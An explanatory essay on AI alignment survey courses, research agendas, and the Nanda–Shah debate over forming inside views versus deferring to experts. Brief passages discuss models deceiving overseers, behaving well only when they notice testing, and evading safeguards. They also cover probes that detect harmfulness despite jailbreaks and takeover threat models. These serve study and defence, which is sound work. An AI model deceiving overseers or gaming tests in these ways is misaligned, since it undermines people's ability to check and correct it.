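# Introductory survey courses in AI alignment as a way to form research judgment

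## What the courses are and what research judgment means

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and also the field that studies this problem. Its researchers follow different agendas, each with its own account of what could go wrong and how the work would help, and they often doubt that the other agendas will succeed. Many newcomers first meet these agendas in a survey course, a short course that introduces many of them, mostly through reading and discussion. Participants take it in a small group, called a cohort, led by a facilitator.

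The largest provider is BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic organisation with offices in San Francisco and London. More than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses, according to its *About us* page, though this includes courses on AI governance and biosecurity. Someone who finishes a course on alignment can usually name the main research agendas and say roughly what each is for. It is much harder to know whether they can also tell promising research from poor research, and people in the field disagree about whether a few weeks of reading could teach that.

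### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

The courses grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, that discussed technical papers on AI safety. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the group, writes in *How educational courses help build fields* that newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. Beginners working alone in 2020 were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website that mixed important papers with half-formed ideas, which beginners could not tell apart. The alternative was to ask researchers for a call, which took up the researchers' time and favoured people who were not afraid of looking foolish. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for a college magazine, Bernardi (2023) says it took four years to reach the forefront of the field this way.

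In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, an organiser in Cambridge, talked the problem over with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student there working on the foundations of alignment. Ngo offered to compile a curriculum. Ten people who led AI safety groups around the world tried it out between January and March 2021, in two cohorts of five, with Ngo facilitating one and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger the other. Ngo then revised the readings, and Erwan opened a second round to applicants everywhere. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. That summer 168 participants and 28 facilitators took part in the programme, which soon went by the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks rather than one narrow kind.)

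Bernardi began running the courses in 2021 and founded BlueDot Impact with Erwan and Will Saunter in August 2022. In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact said it wanted more people to work on pressing problems "in an informed way" and participants to engage "deeply and critically" with the literature. Its courses took in 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It now says its mission is to build a workforce, and its technical course comes with introductions to hiring managers, small grants and help applying for fellowships. Success at that mission depends on what participants go on to do, so a course could achieve it without making anyone a better judge of research.

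The present course is also organised differently from the old one. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 convinced BlueDot Impact's staff that the pace of AI progress had changed. They interviewed more than 50 experts, and in 2025 BlueDot announced that it would rebuild its courses around "defence in depth", which means stacking several independent safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Roughly half of Ngo's earlier curriculum covered why AI might be dangerous, and the rest covered proposed solutions one family at a time, with notes on the weaknesses of each. When research agendas are presented as layers of one defence, participants have less reason to ask whether one of them rests on a mistake.

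Other groups run their own versions. Student groups at Harvard and MIT adapted Ngo's curriculum into eight two-hour meetings, with all the reading done in the room because they found this worked better than assigning it as homework. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), at MIT, is still an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. At Harvard, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* also lasts eight weeks and runs every semester and summer. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* brings 10 to 12 people together on five Monday evenings from 23 November to 21 December 2026. It follows the curriculum of BlueDot Impact's general course on AI strategy, which needs no technical background.

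### A week in 2021 and a week in 2026

A participant in the summer of 2021 was most likely in their mid-twenties. The organisers put participants in groups of about five with similar knowledge of machine learning. Before each meeting they had about two hours of reading, which they then discussed on Zoom for an hour and a half with a facilitator, who had a guide with suggested questions. After seven weeks, they could spend about ten hours on a small project of their own. The 83 participants who returned a feedback form put in an average of 4.8 hours a week, well over the three and a half that the plan implied. The curriculum also set longer questions to think through alone, but most participants found these of little use or never did them, because facilitators did not ask about them in the meeting.

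A slightly later version of the curriculum, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, illustrates what the two hours held. Its fifth week has five core readings from 2018 to 2021, with listed times totalling 110 minutes. One is a blog post about a model that learned to summarise whole books by summarising small pieces first. Another proposes "debate", in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and the last describes problems researchers found when they tried debate with people. During the meeting, participants play a simple version of the debate game. Afterwards they might discuss how much it matters that debate can only train a system to answer questions.

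In November 2026 the standard technical course was BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. It takes 30 hours, which participants can spread over six weeks or pack into six days. For each unit they do two to three hours of reading and writing and then join around eight peers and an expert facilitator for a two-hour video call. The course is free. Applicants should already know in outline how developers train a language model, and a two-hour preparatory course covers that for those who don't. BlueDot Impact's outline of May 2026 has six units:

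1. The technical challenge with AI.
2. Training safer models, on the choice of training data, on teaching a model right from wrong, and on further safety techniques.
3. Detecting danger, on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. Participants also look at how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its models.
4. Understanding AI, on interpretability.
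5. Minimising harm, on defences for the case where the earlier measures have failed.
6. Start contributing, in which participants choose a focus and write a one-page plan.

A guide by a biosecurity course facilitator, which BlueDot Impact published in August 2026, describes how the group call runs, though the details may differ in the technical course. Two days ahead, the facilitator reminds everyone to prepare and asks who is taking which optional topic, so that the group covers all of them. Participants write what they learned and what still puzzles them in a shared document, then explain their topics to one another in breakout rooms. The facilitator raises a virtual hand when anyone talks for more than a minute or two. The facilitator also writes out answers to the exercises beforehand, which makes it easier to challenge participants' answers. The four company options in unit 3, which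 take an hour each, would suit this approach well, but each participant would study one company's practice and learn about the other three from people who also had only an hour to prepare.

BlueDot Impact tells prospective students with a research background that the course will give them a "map" of the field, showing where their skills would matter most. That seems to be about what people get. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer reports having "at least a working map" of previously unfamiliar areas, and says the interpretability unit changed what they are working on. The May outline allows a little over two and a half hours of preparation for that unit. That is not long for such a big decision, and it would be good to know what the engineer based it on.

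### Three agendas

Three agendas will serve as examples: interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations. They differ in their methods and in what must be true of AI for the work to be useful.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Developers train a network rather than writing it line by line, so nobody knows what its billions of numbers are for. The researchers look for parts of the network that correspond to recognisable concepts or steps of reasoning, hoping to check what a model is actually computing when it gives a reassuring answer. They assume that the computation can be broken down into pieces people can understand, and that their methods will still work as models grow.

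Interpretability researchers object that scalable oversight judges a model by its output, since a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. MAIA's *Week 6*, the interpretability week of the MIT course, covers techniques that can detect this awareness inside a model even when its answers don't show it. Interpretability researchers can also object that agent foundations research has little connection to existing networks. But interpretability has had disappointments too. Astral Codex Ten describes excitement after an early success with an artificially simple network of 512 neurons, then renewed confusion by 2024 and 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious form is "probably dead", but defended interpretability as one safeguard among several.

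Scalable oversight addresses a weakness in ordinary training. People rate a model's answers, or train a second model to imitate their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can learn to score well with answers that would not survive careful scrutiny, and that this danger grows as the work becomes harder for people to check. Researchers therefore try to strengthen the supervisor by splitting a hard task into pieces that a person can check, or by having AI systems find faults in each other's answers. They assume that with this help, checking work will remain easier than doing it, and that a model that behaved well under good supervision will continue to behave well without it.

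Ngo told participants that these methods had been tested less on existing problems than ordinary ones, but that there were better arguments for why they might still work on far more capable systems. A supporter of scalable oversight can doubt interpretability because the understanding may come too late, and because knowing how a network works does not by itself tell anyone how to train a better one. Agent foundations looks even more remote to such a supporter, because it offers nothing to use on the model a company is training this year.

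Agent foundations is theoretical work, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Its researchers want a mathematical account of what an agent is, including how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself, or how confident it should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet proved. BlueDot Impact calls it "in some ways" the basic science of alignment, and notes that the field still has no agreed definition of alignment. Supporters distrust the other two agendas because both are tied to today's kind of neural networks, and the systems that matter most may work differently. They assume that a general theory exists, that people can find it in time, and that it will apply to whatever developers build. In his notes, Ngo warns of many disagreements about how relevant agent foundations is to systems based on deep learning.

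How much of this participants study depends on the year. In 2022 Ngo gave scalable oversight a week, interpretability a week and agent foundations a third of a week. Agent foundations was later dropped. It is not among the twelve units of BlueDot Impact's later course, *AI Alignment*, and the description just quoted comes from a list of topics that the October 2024 course had no room for. One reader of Bernardi's essay wanted to build a separate course on the subject but still thought the cut reasonable. If powerful AI is coming soon, slow theoretical work is less pressing, and beginners gain little from a week that leaves them asking why they had to study the subject.

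Scalable oversight has shrunk too. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, it had its own unit, with an hour and 50 minutes of reading. By April 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covered it under "More safety techniques", where the three required readings took 25 minutes in total and everything specifically on debate was optional. Interpretability kept its own unit. To its credit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* includes critics as well as advocates: the required list for July 2026 has an interview with Nanda and a piece titled "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". A recent participant is therefore fairly well placed to compare interpretability with the objections to it, but has much less material for comparing it with scalable oversight, and no unit on agent foundations.

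### Inside view, deference and judgment

Suppose two participants finish a course believing that scalable oversight is the most promising of the three. The first can explain why, can say which assumption the argument depends on most, and knows roughly what finding would change their mind. The second believes it because the facilitator does, and the facilitator works at a leading lab. Alignment researchers say that the first participant has an inside view, a belief that a person holds because they can give the reasons for it themselves. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a prediction based on the details of a case instead of the record of similar cases.) The second participant is deferring, which means holding a belief, or acting on it, because someone they trust holds it.

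Deference and independent judgment can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A participant who has read the right blog post can recite the reasons for a view and still be deferring, if hearing that the author had changed their mind would be enough to change the participant's. Deference is not a fault in itself. Nobody has time to examine every claim they rely on, and a beginner who defers to a good researcher may well end up on a better project than one who reasons everything out and gets it wrong.

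An inside view therefore differs from research judgment, which is the ability to tell promising research questions, methods and results from poor ones. Many researchers call it research taste. The term covers at least three abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

Research judgment includes choosing between agendas. Someone choosing whether to spend the next two years on interpretability or scalable oversight has to weigh the assumptions described above, most of which no experiment has settled. It helps to be able to challenge an assumption with a concrete case. In Ngo's exercise on splitting up tasks, participants practise this by describing a task at which a team does little better than its best member and explaining why dividing the work helps so little. A good example is also a case where this part of scalable oversight might fail.

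Research judgment also includes choosing a question within an agenda. A person who has settled on scalable oversight could pursue many questions, such as whether debate still works when the judge knows much less than the debaters, or which kinds of task are hard to split into parts. A good question can be answered with the available time and equipment, and its answer would change what other people do next. To recognize such questions, a researcher needs to know what others have already tried and have some sense of which experiments take a week and which take a year.

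The last is reading a result correctly. Suppose a team trains a model to lie on some questions and reports that a detector using the model's internals catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags only 5% of the honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie in ordinary use, then 100,000 answers include 100 lies, of which the detector catches 95, and 99,900 honest answers, of which it flags 4,995. About 98% of the alarms are false. A careful reader would also ask whether lying would look the same in the internals of a model that had picked it up without being deliberately trained to lie.

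Survey courses help most directly with choosing between research agendas. MAIA, for instance, expects participants to be able to make the strongest case both for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI, and BlueDot Impact sets aside nearly two hours of its last unit for choosing a focus. Participants get less practice in choosing a research question. In one of Ngo's exercises, they design an experiment to test whether training a network to remove some trait has only taught it to hide the trait. This is a real research question, but participants don't run the experiment, so they never learn whether it would have been informative.

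Reading results probably gets the least attention. Ngo says the curriculum does not aim to teach programming or machine learning skills. In several cases it assigns a blog post about a paper and makes the paper itself optional, for those with a strong background. This is sensible in a course that has two hours a week and takes people without much training. But a blog post tends to give the main finding and leave out much of what a reader would need to doubt it. Someone could finish such a course with good reasons for preferring one agenda to another and still take the detector's 95% at face value.

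## Whether newcomers should try to form their own view

People entering alignment often hear that they should work out for themselves which research matters, and a survey course is one place where they try. Researchers disagree about whether this is good advice for beginners. In 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda discussed the question with Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is Nanda's manager. Nanda thought that people placed too much importance on having an inside view. Shah often encouraged newcomers to develop one, and he thought Nanda had left out the main reason for doing so.

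### How the advice went wrong for Nanda

Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, describes hearing the advice to form his own views while he was also considering a career in quantitative finance. He took it to mean that he had to work out alone, before graduating, whether AI was really dangerous and which research agenda was best. It seemed shameful to work on something because cleverer people recommended it. But there were many agendas, and the clever people contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong about something he was supposed to get right within months. The anxiety nearly made him leave the field.

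It helped Nanda to spend a year trying things. He did three research internships in a row, on theory, on fairness and bias, and on interpretability, and took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. A researcher at OpenAI told him about starting without clear views and forming them gradually by working among other researchers. Nanda then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability. He wasn't sure this was the best choice, but he knew he could leave. Several months later he still had large gaps in his understanding, where he was confused or deferring to others, but he didn't think they were holding him back much.

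This is one person's story, and Nanda says he is anxious by temperament and bad with uncertainty. When Shah asked him what fraction of people who try to build an inside view have this kind of trouble, Nanda guessed 40%, but noted that the people who had told him about it were far from a random sample.

### Four reasons to have an inside view

Nanda lists four reasons for forming an inside view: truth, the health of the community's thinking, motivation and research quality. Most people would probably give truth as their reason, but he finds it the least convincing. It is easy to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and he would happily average their opinions. People who think for themselves help the community by sometimes noticing what the experts have missed and by slowing the spread of secondhand opinions, but Nanda would spend at most 5% of his effort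 on this.

Among the reasons to form your own view, Nanda cares most about motivation, since he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he admits that people vary. His second reason is research quality. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they make them better when they have a good sense of why the work matters and what is really going on. Nanda distinguishes this sense from knowing whether the agenda is useful in the end. Pure mathematicians need the same sense, and someone can do good alignment research that does nothing to reduce the danger from AI.

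In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, Nanda (2022) suggested listing five respected alignment researchers and going with the majority on every question, or even picking one of the five at random and believing everything that person believes. He predicted that either method would get closer to the truth than the vast majority of inside views. He argued that people find their own inside views compelling even though these views contradict other people's. He also argued that predicting when AGI will arrive without deferring to anyone would require mastering economics, computer hardware, international relations and deep learning, among other subjects.

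Nobody has tested Nanda's prediction, and testing it would be difficult because nobody knows yet which agendas were right. That uncertainty also weakens the case for deferring to experts. Nanda advises asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world. Mathematicians find out when a proof fails, so he is reluctant to disagree with them, but he is much more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers. In this respect, choosing between alignment agendas looks more like moral philosophy. An interpretability researcher may learn within days that an experiment has failed, but could work for years without learning whether interpretability was the right field. By Nanda's standard, a beginner should defer readily on how to run an experiment and less readily on which agenda will matter. But beginners get no feedback on which agenda will matter either, so this is no reason for them to trust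 their own guesses instead.

Nanda has since warned people about deferring to him. He wrote in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025) that audiences take his big-picture opinions far too seriously because he is good at interpretability, when research success is only weak evidence of good strategic judgment. He also refuses to say in public how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. Both points make a vote among five researchers chosen partly for their status look less attractive. His newer advice is to learn what many people think, well enough to argue each position coherently, and then combine the positions into an overall view. He still calls forming one's own view "somewhat overrated". Learning many positions well enough to argue them is close to what a good survey course asks for, so someone could share Nanda's doubts about inside views and still recommend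 the course.

### Ten researchers with ten views

To explain why research quality matters, Nanda imagines a world with ten good alignment researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who can't tell which of them is right should give each view 10% credence. Nanda argues that the newcomer should still pick one researcher at random, adopt that person's views completely and commit fully to that agenda. The newcomer would get much more research done, and he thinks the expected value would be much higher even if only one of the ten is correct.

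This doesn't follow without a further assumption. Suppose that only work on the correct agenda has value, in proportion to the effort spent on it. A newcomer who spends a whole career on one of ten agendas has a one in ten chance of choosing the correct one, so they contribute a tenth of a career's useful work on average. A newcomer who divides their time equally between all ten is certain to contribute that much. The two strategies have the same expected value, but dividing the time carries less risk.

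Let f(x) be the value of spending a share x of one's effort on the correct agenda. If one of ten agendas is correct, concentrating on one agenda chosen at random is worth f(1)/10 on average, while splitting effort equally among all ten is worth f(1/10). Concentrating is therefore better only if f(1) is more than ten times f(1/10), meaning that ten times the effort must produce more than ten times the value.

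Concentrating on one research agenda is often better than dividing time among several, because each takes time to learn. Suppose a newcomer has 24 months, there are ten agendas, and each takes six months to learn before the newcomer can do anything useful in it. Dividing the time equally gives each agenda 2.4 months, which is too short to learn any of them. Concentrating leaves 18 months of useful work with a 10% chance that it is on the correct agenda, or 1.8 months on average. Splitting is better if the earliest work on an agenda is by far the most valuable. If value grows with the square root of effort, and full effort on the correct agenda is worth 1, concentrating is worth 0.1 on average and splitting about 0.32. Nanda says that many of his own projects feel like picking low-hanging fruit, which may support splitting, but he had to learn the subject first. On balance, his conclusion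 that concentrating is "much better" seems right for anyone who wants to do research, though how much better depends on how long the learning takes.

The newcomer in this example borrows a complete view from somebody else, while privately giving it only a 10% chance of being true, and never forms their own. The example is a good argument for studying a view in depth, but it has little bearing on whether newcomers should think independently.

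If many newcomers choose at random among the ten agendas, every agenda gets people, whereas if they all follow the most famous researcher, nine get nobody and there is a 90% chance that everyone has joined the wrong one. Nanda wants every agenda to have enough people, including those he thinks are worthless, and he suggests that newcomers who defer should choose the one that suits them best. Course participants can't judge whether an agenda suits them if they have barely heard of it. Someone well suited to agent foundations could take BlueDot Impact's present course without learning that they were.

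### Alice and Bob

In a comment on Nanda's August post, Shah wrote that the reason to form an inside view is that it enables better research. He was surprised that Nanda barely mentioned this point after making it in the earlier post. Shah thinks the long debate about whether deference or independent thought leads to truer beliefs is mostly irrelevant to researchers, because they are trying to find out things that nobody knows yet.

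He quoted an example from his earlier advice. Bob, a newcomer, asks Alice, an alignment expert he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. She says it is probably the robustness of neural networks, which roughly means getting them to behave reliably in unusual conditions. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what a solution might look like, but she has summarized it in one word. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably make networks robust in some way that Alice didn't mean and that does nothing for alignment.

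Shah would have Bob first spend some time thinking about how solving robustness would reduce the danger. Bob might conclude that another topic is more valuable, such as impact regularisation, which means discouraging an AI system from having large effects on its surroundings. If Bob had to bet on who was right, he should still bet on Alice. But he has to choose a project, and Shah supposes that Bob has perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, because he doesn't share Alice's understanding of it, and perhaps a 50% chance on impact regularisation.

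With those numbers, Bob should choose robustness only if progress there is worth more than 50 times as much as progress on impact regularisation. Even great trust in Alice doesn't justify a ratio that high. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that progress on robustness, her topic, is worth ten units and progress on impact regularisation, his own, is worth one, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the values are reversed. Progress on robustness is then worth 9.1 units on average and progress on impact regularisation 1.9. Multiplying by his chances of success gives 0.09 for robustness and 0.95 for impact regularisation, so Bob should still work on his own topic even though he believes Alice is almost certainly right.

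This argument depends almost entirely on the 1% and 50% figures, which Shah offered only as an illustration. Fifty per cent seems generous for a beginner. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, a guide by someone who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, cautions beginners against looking for an idea everyone else has missed, since they are most likely too inexperienced to succeed. Their ideas also tend to be too loosely connected to important topics for people to care about the answer. The guide recommends extending an existing line of work. Suppose Bob's chance on his own topic is 5%, and a few months with Alice's papers would raise his chance on hers to 5% as well. Then he should work on whichever topic is more valuable, and Alice can judge that better than he can.

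Shah also conceded that he should probably edit the advice to mention that Bob could carry out Alice's agenda if she were available to mentor him, and that this would probably do more good directly than either of the other options. Nanda's position is very similar. He thinks a newcomer starts by borrowing a research mentor's way of thinking, then gradually absorbs it and adds to it. He credits his own improvement at Anthropic to having Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher there, available to advise him.

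A mentor doesn't need to give much time. In September 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, that he supervises newcomers in pairs and meets each pair for 90 minutes a week. He does try to select people who can already work fairly independently, and he takes on only eight every six months or so, a tiny fraction of those who take survey courses. Even with many other mentors in the field, plenty of people will finish a survey course without a mentor. These people most need to understand why a topic matters before they start work on it.

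### What they agreed on

Nanda accepted most of this. He replied that an inside view is important for anyone who wants to lead research, for reasons separate from its accuracy, and that he had understated this. He thought a person could form one on the job or during a PhD, while doing research under a mentor. But he had also been writing for people who were still deciding whether to enter the field, and for people in policy, operations and community building, who in his experience were under strong pressure to have a view.

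This surprised Shah, who had assumed the post was for researchers. He wanted everyone else to understand the arguments only well enough to respond sensibly to new questions, and he proposed a test of that understanding. He would not expect them to defend a detailed opinion on every agenda against criticism from senior researchers.

For both of them, the need to form a view depends on whether the person is going to lead research. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, had already divided alignment jobs roughly this way. Research leads come up with agendas and usually have a PhD or a comparable record, while research helpers carry out projects that the leads propose and need less experience. A helper with a good lead can rely on the lead's view. A course organiser can't easily sort applicants this way, because many don't yet know which they will be.

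Some people who never do research also need a view. A commenter on Nanda's first post, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, has to decide which projects to support and which posts to promote. Funders face the same problem. Nanda says that community builders can do without views on hard technical questions, since their job is to help others form theirs. That seems fair for someone who books rooms, but it is harder to accept for someone who chooses the readings, because whoever cut agent foundations from a curriculum must have had some opinion about it.

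Nanda and Shah never fully agreed on how people form an inside view. Nanda told readers not to lock themselves in a room and meditate on safety, because views form better alongside practical work. Shah replied that he had formed his own view more or less by doing what Nanda advised against. He had spent months reading, thinking and talking with other junior doctoral students in Berkeley, and his attempts to contribute during that time had been mostly irrelevant. He agreed that people develop a view of a particular topic by working on it. For the overall question of how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, he saw little alternative to thinking, since nobody can run experiments on AGI. Nanda allowed that his advice might not generalise. Shah's experience is encouraging for courses built on reading and discussion, but he needed months and BlueDot Impact's course takes 30 hours. After more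 than a year of full-time research, Nanda still described himself as very confused.

They also differed over whether a person can understand a view without being able to evaluate it. Nanda thought this was possible. He could see why people expected AGI soon if models kept improving predictably with size, but he didn't know why they expected that improvement to continue. Shah said that this was the part Nanda didn't understand, and he thought the disagreement was mostly about words. Course participants may find it hard to notice such gaps, because a borrowed assumption can feel like part of the argument. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* suggests writing down what one believes and why, without looking anything up. Writers get stuck at the assumptions they have been taking on trust. Nanda recommends similar written exercises.

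Another commenter on the August post took a middle position, arguing that deferring works well for ideas other people have already had but fails when a researcher needs a new one. Newcomers should therefore let people they respect guide them to a part of the problem, then learn for themselves what is going on there. Shah also called it reasonable to choose a domain by deferring and build an inside view only within it, though he thought the choice of what to work on was important enough to benefit from a broader inside view.

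This middle view is probably the most practical advice for someone who wants to do research, but survey courses are poorly suited to it. They help most with choosing between agendas, which is the choice newcomers are advised to defer on, and give the least practice in thinking independently about research questions and results.

### What they have said since

The demand for people who can lead research has changed, at least on Shah's team. In 2023, in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said that conceptual progress in areas such as interpretability and scalable oversight needed people with strong intuitions and good research taste, and that the bottleneck was generally people who could lead projects or build a team. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he said that his team now had plenty of ideas, and that over the previous year or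 two it had increasingly needed people who wanted to "do the obvious thing and land it". He explained in an extract that Wiblin published with the episode that a change that makes Google's Gemini model safer can have unexpected effects on a hundred other things the model has to do well. Shah still wanted research taste, partly because someone has to design good tests of whether a safeguard works. This is one team's experience inside a large company, and an independent researcher would still be in Bob's position.

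In the September 2025 interview, Nanda advised beginners not to worry about research taste at first. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether the code works, but a researcher may need months to find out whether a project was a good idea, so taste takes much longer to learn. He suggested that beginners learn the quicker skills first and rely on a mentor's taste in the meantime. Those without a mentor could do unambitious projects, such as small improvements to existing papers, without worrying much about whether the idea was good. He also said that the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD can be a good place to learn how, because students are often free to do what they want.

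A beginner who follows this advice can put off developing research taste for a while. But they still have to pick a mentor to apply to or a paper to improve on, and either choice will have them working on someone else's research agenda for the next few months.

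## The case for surveying the field first

Choosing a mentor also means choosing an agenda, and students can only choose among agendas they have heard of. A student whose first contact with alignment is a friend's interpretability project may go into interpretability and do good work there without having chosen it over anything else. Even Bob, in Shah's example, could only prefer his own topic to Alice's because he knew about both. Supporters of survey courses think beginners should see the main alternatives before they commit years to one of them, and 30 hours is little time compared with a PhD.

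Recruiting for alignment is a little like recruiting physicists if no university taught physics. Applicants would have learned from whatever books they happened to find. One might know a lot of quantum mechanics but no thermodynamics, another the reverse, and neither would know what they had missed. A shared introduction gives everyone the same basic knowledge, so employers and colleagues know what they can assume. But physics students also spend years on problem sets and laboratory work, which is probably how they learn to tell a sound calculation from a bad one. A survey course introduces the topics but offers little of that practice.

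### Gaps and fit

Self-taught readers in alignment seem to have gaps like these. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is by a software engineer who had done some reading before the course but had never seriously engaged with several areas, including how to evaluate models and how AI could cause harm. People who teach themselves tend to follow links from one post to the next, so what they miss depends a lot on where they started.

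A good reading list would also fill these gaps, so they support having a curriculum more than having a course. BlueDot Impact puts the materials for its general strategy course online for anyone to use, and says that people apply for its community, grants and advice. The course helps people get through the curriculum. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024), the specialist who worked on BlueDot Impact's technical courses, reports that participants valued the discussions partly because they helped them understand the readings and made them keep up.

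Breadth also has drawbacks. The June 2024 course added a session on robustness, "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and control, and Jones thought the extra week had probably lowered attendance. The interpretability session had the highest ratings for its readings, but it also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the material very hard. Some wanted two sessions on it, which would mean dropping something else in a course of fixed length.

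Supporters also argue that people should know the options because different skills suit different work. In a list of rival strategies for AI safety, BlueDot Impact (2025) suggests technical researchers for plans in which responsible developers build advanced AI first, political experts for plans that rely on treaties or threats, and entrepreneurs for plans to make society more resilient. These categories are too coarse to help someone choose between interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations, which all need technical researchers but involve different kinds of work. Nanda compares interpretability to biology, which is messy and lacks the elegant laws of physics. Someone who wants theorems might be happier in agent foundations, though it is harder to learn from reading whether they would be good at it.

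### What the experts disagree about

Newcomers can't just take experts' advice, because experts disagree on what to do. Before its redesign, BlueDot Impact interviewed experts and asked them when AI would be capable enough to pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep such systems under control, and how quickly the most advanced abilities would reach bad actors. It also asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would want before acting.

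The experts' strategies ranged from central government control over the training and use of AI to fully decentralised training alongside efforts to make society more resilient. According to BlueDot Impact, people who worried most about bad actors favoured central control, and people who worried most about concentration of power favoured decentralisation. These positions are hard to combine because each side's remedy makes the other side's problem worse. A newcomer who had talked to only one side might not realise there was a choice to make.

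BlueDot Impact responded by planning courses on the whole range of work, which it sorted into five layers of defence: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what a dangerous model can do, withstanding the harm it causes, and adapting society to advanced AI. It put interpretability in the second layer and alignment techniques in the third. Four parallel courses would span these layers, covering general strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering", which means building resilient infrastructure. BlueDot hoped to train treaty negotiators, chip security experts, economists and philosophers, among others.

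BlueDot Impact argued that people should debate how thick each layer should be, not whether society needs it. This is sensible for many safeguards, but it ignores part of the disagreement in the interviews. Someone who thinks central control is itself the main danger would expect a thicker first layer to make things worse.

Layered safeguards also protect less than they seem to if they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the premise that every alignment technique has conditions under which it may fail, and ask whether different techniques share them. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If half of each safeguard's failures have one common cause, such as a model that is good at hiding what it does, all three fail together at least 5%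 of the time, 50 times as often. Someone who knows only one of the three techniques can't ask whether this might happen. This seems to me a better argument for breadth than the need to choose a career, because it also applies to people who have already chosen one.

Other interviews found that the disagreement extends into technical work. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a report published by FAR.AI, describes interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. Six favoured interpretability, the most popular research direction, and two opposed it. One person wanted a pause in AI development, while three thought campaigning for one was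 a mistake.

McLean's counts are not survey results, because they include only the people who brought up a topic, and silence doesn't imply disagreement. McLean also chose interviewees partly for their range of opinion, which may exaggerate how divided the field is. But nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the organisation most associated with agent foundations could not answer the criticism it received.

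Two of the interviewees, Evan Hubinger and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, disagreed about how to find out whether a model is dangerous. Hubinger thought that only interpretability could rule out deception, because researchers who adjust a model's training without it can't tell whether they are making deception more or less likely. Cotra wanted relatively more work on tests of a model's outward behaviour. She said such tests might provide up to 85% of what is needed, while interpretability might reach 100% but only after breakthroughs that there may not be time to make.

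Both experts know the field well and still disagree, so a broad view doesn't settle the question. A survey course can still show a newcomer what the answer depends on, including how much time remains and what falls into the 15% that behavioural tests miss. Catching 85% of problems is very useful if the misses are random, but it may be worth little if the tests miss precisely the models that are skilled at deception. A participant who sees this understands why the experts disagree, although they still can't say who is right.

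Some of the people McLean interviewed would question the value of surveying the field first. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, a handful thought that people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of how their work will help. Four others complained that too many people adopt the opinions of a few leaders. A survey course could help students form their own opinions, but it could also add to the time spent on theories.

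### How an agenda ages

Expert opinion also changes, which gives supporters another reason to avoid learning only one agenda. Nanda's views on interpretability, for example, have changed. When he entered the field, he hoped that researchers could understand everything important inside a neural network. Chris Olah's work had found recognisable parts in image models, such as neurons that detect curves. Nanda studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and worked out the unexpected method it used by examining its internal numbers. He thought the larger project would quite possibly fail, but that success would matter enough to make it worth trying.

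By September 2025 he no longer expected anyone to understand a large model well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceiving people, because models were too messy and deception could hide in whatever remained unexplained. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a "medium big deal". He did not think people should leave the field, and he doubted any other approach could guarantee this either.

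Nanda's preferred methods had also changed. He had become enthusiastic about probes, simple statistical tools that check whether a model's internal numbers contain a particular piece of information. His team tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but a probe could still find the information that the request was harmful. Nanda warned against being too impressed by the high success rate, since people had so far had little chance to try to defeat such probes.

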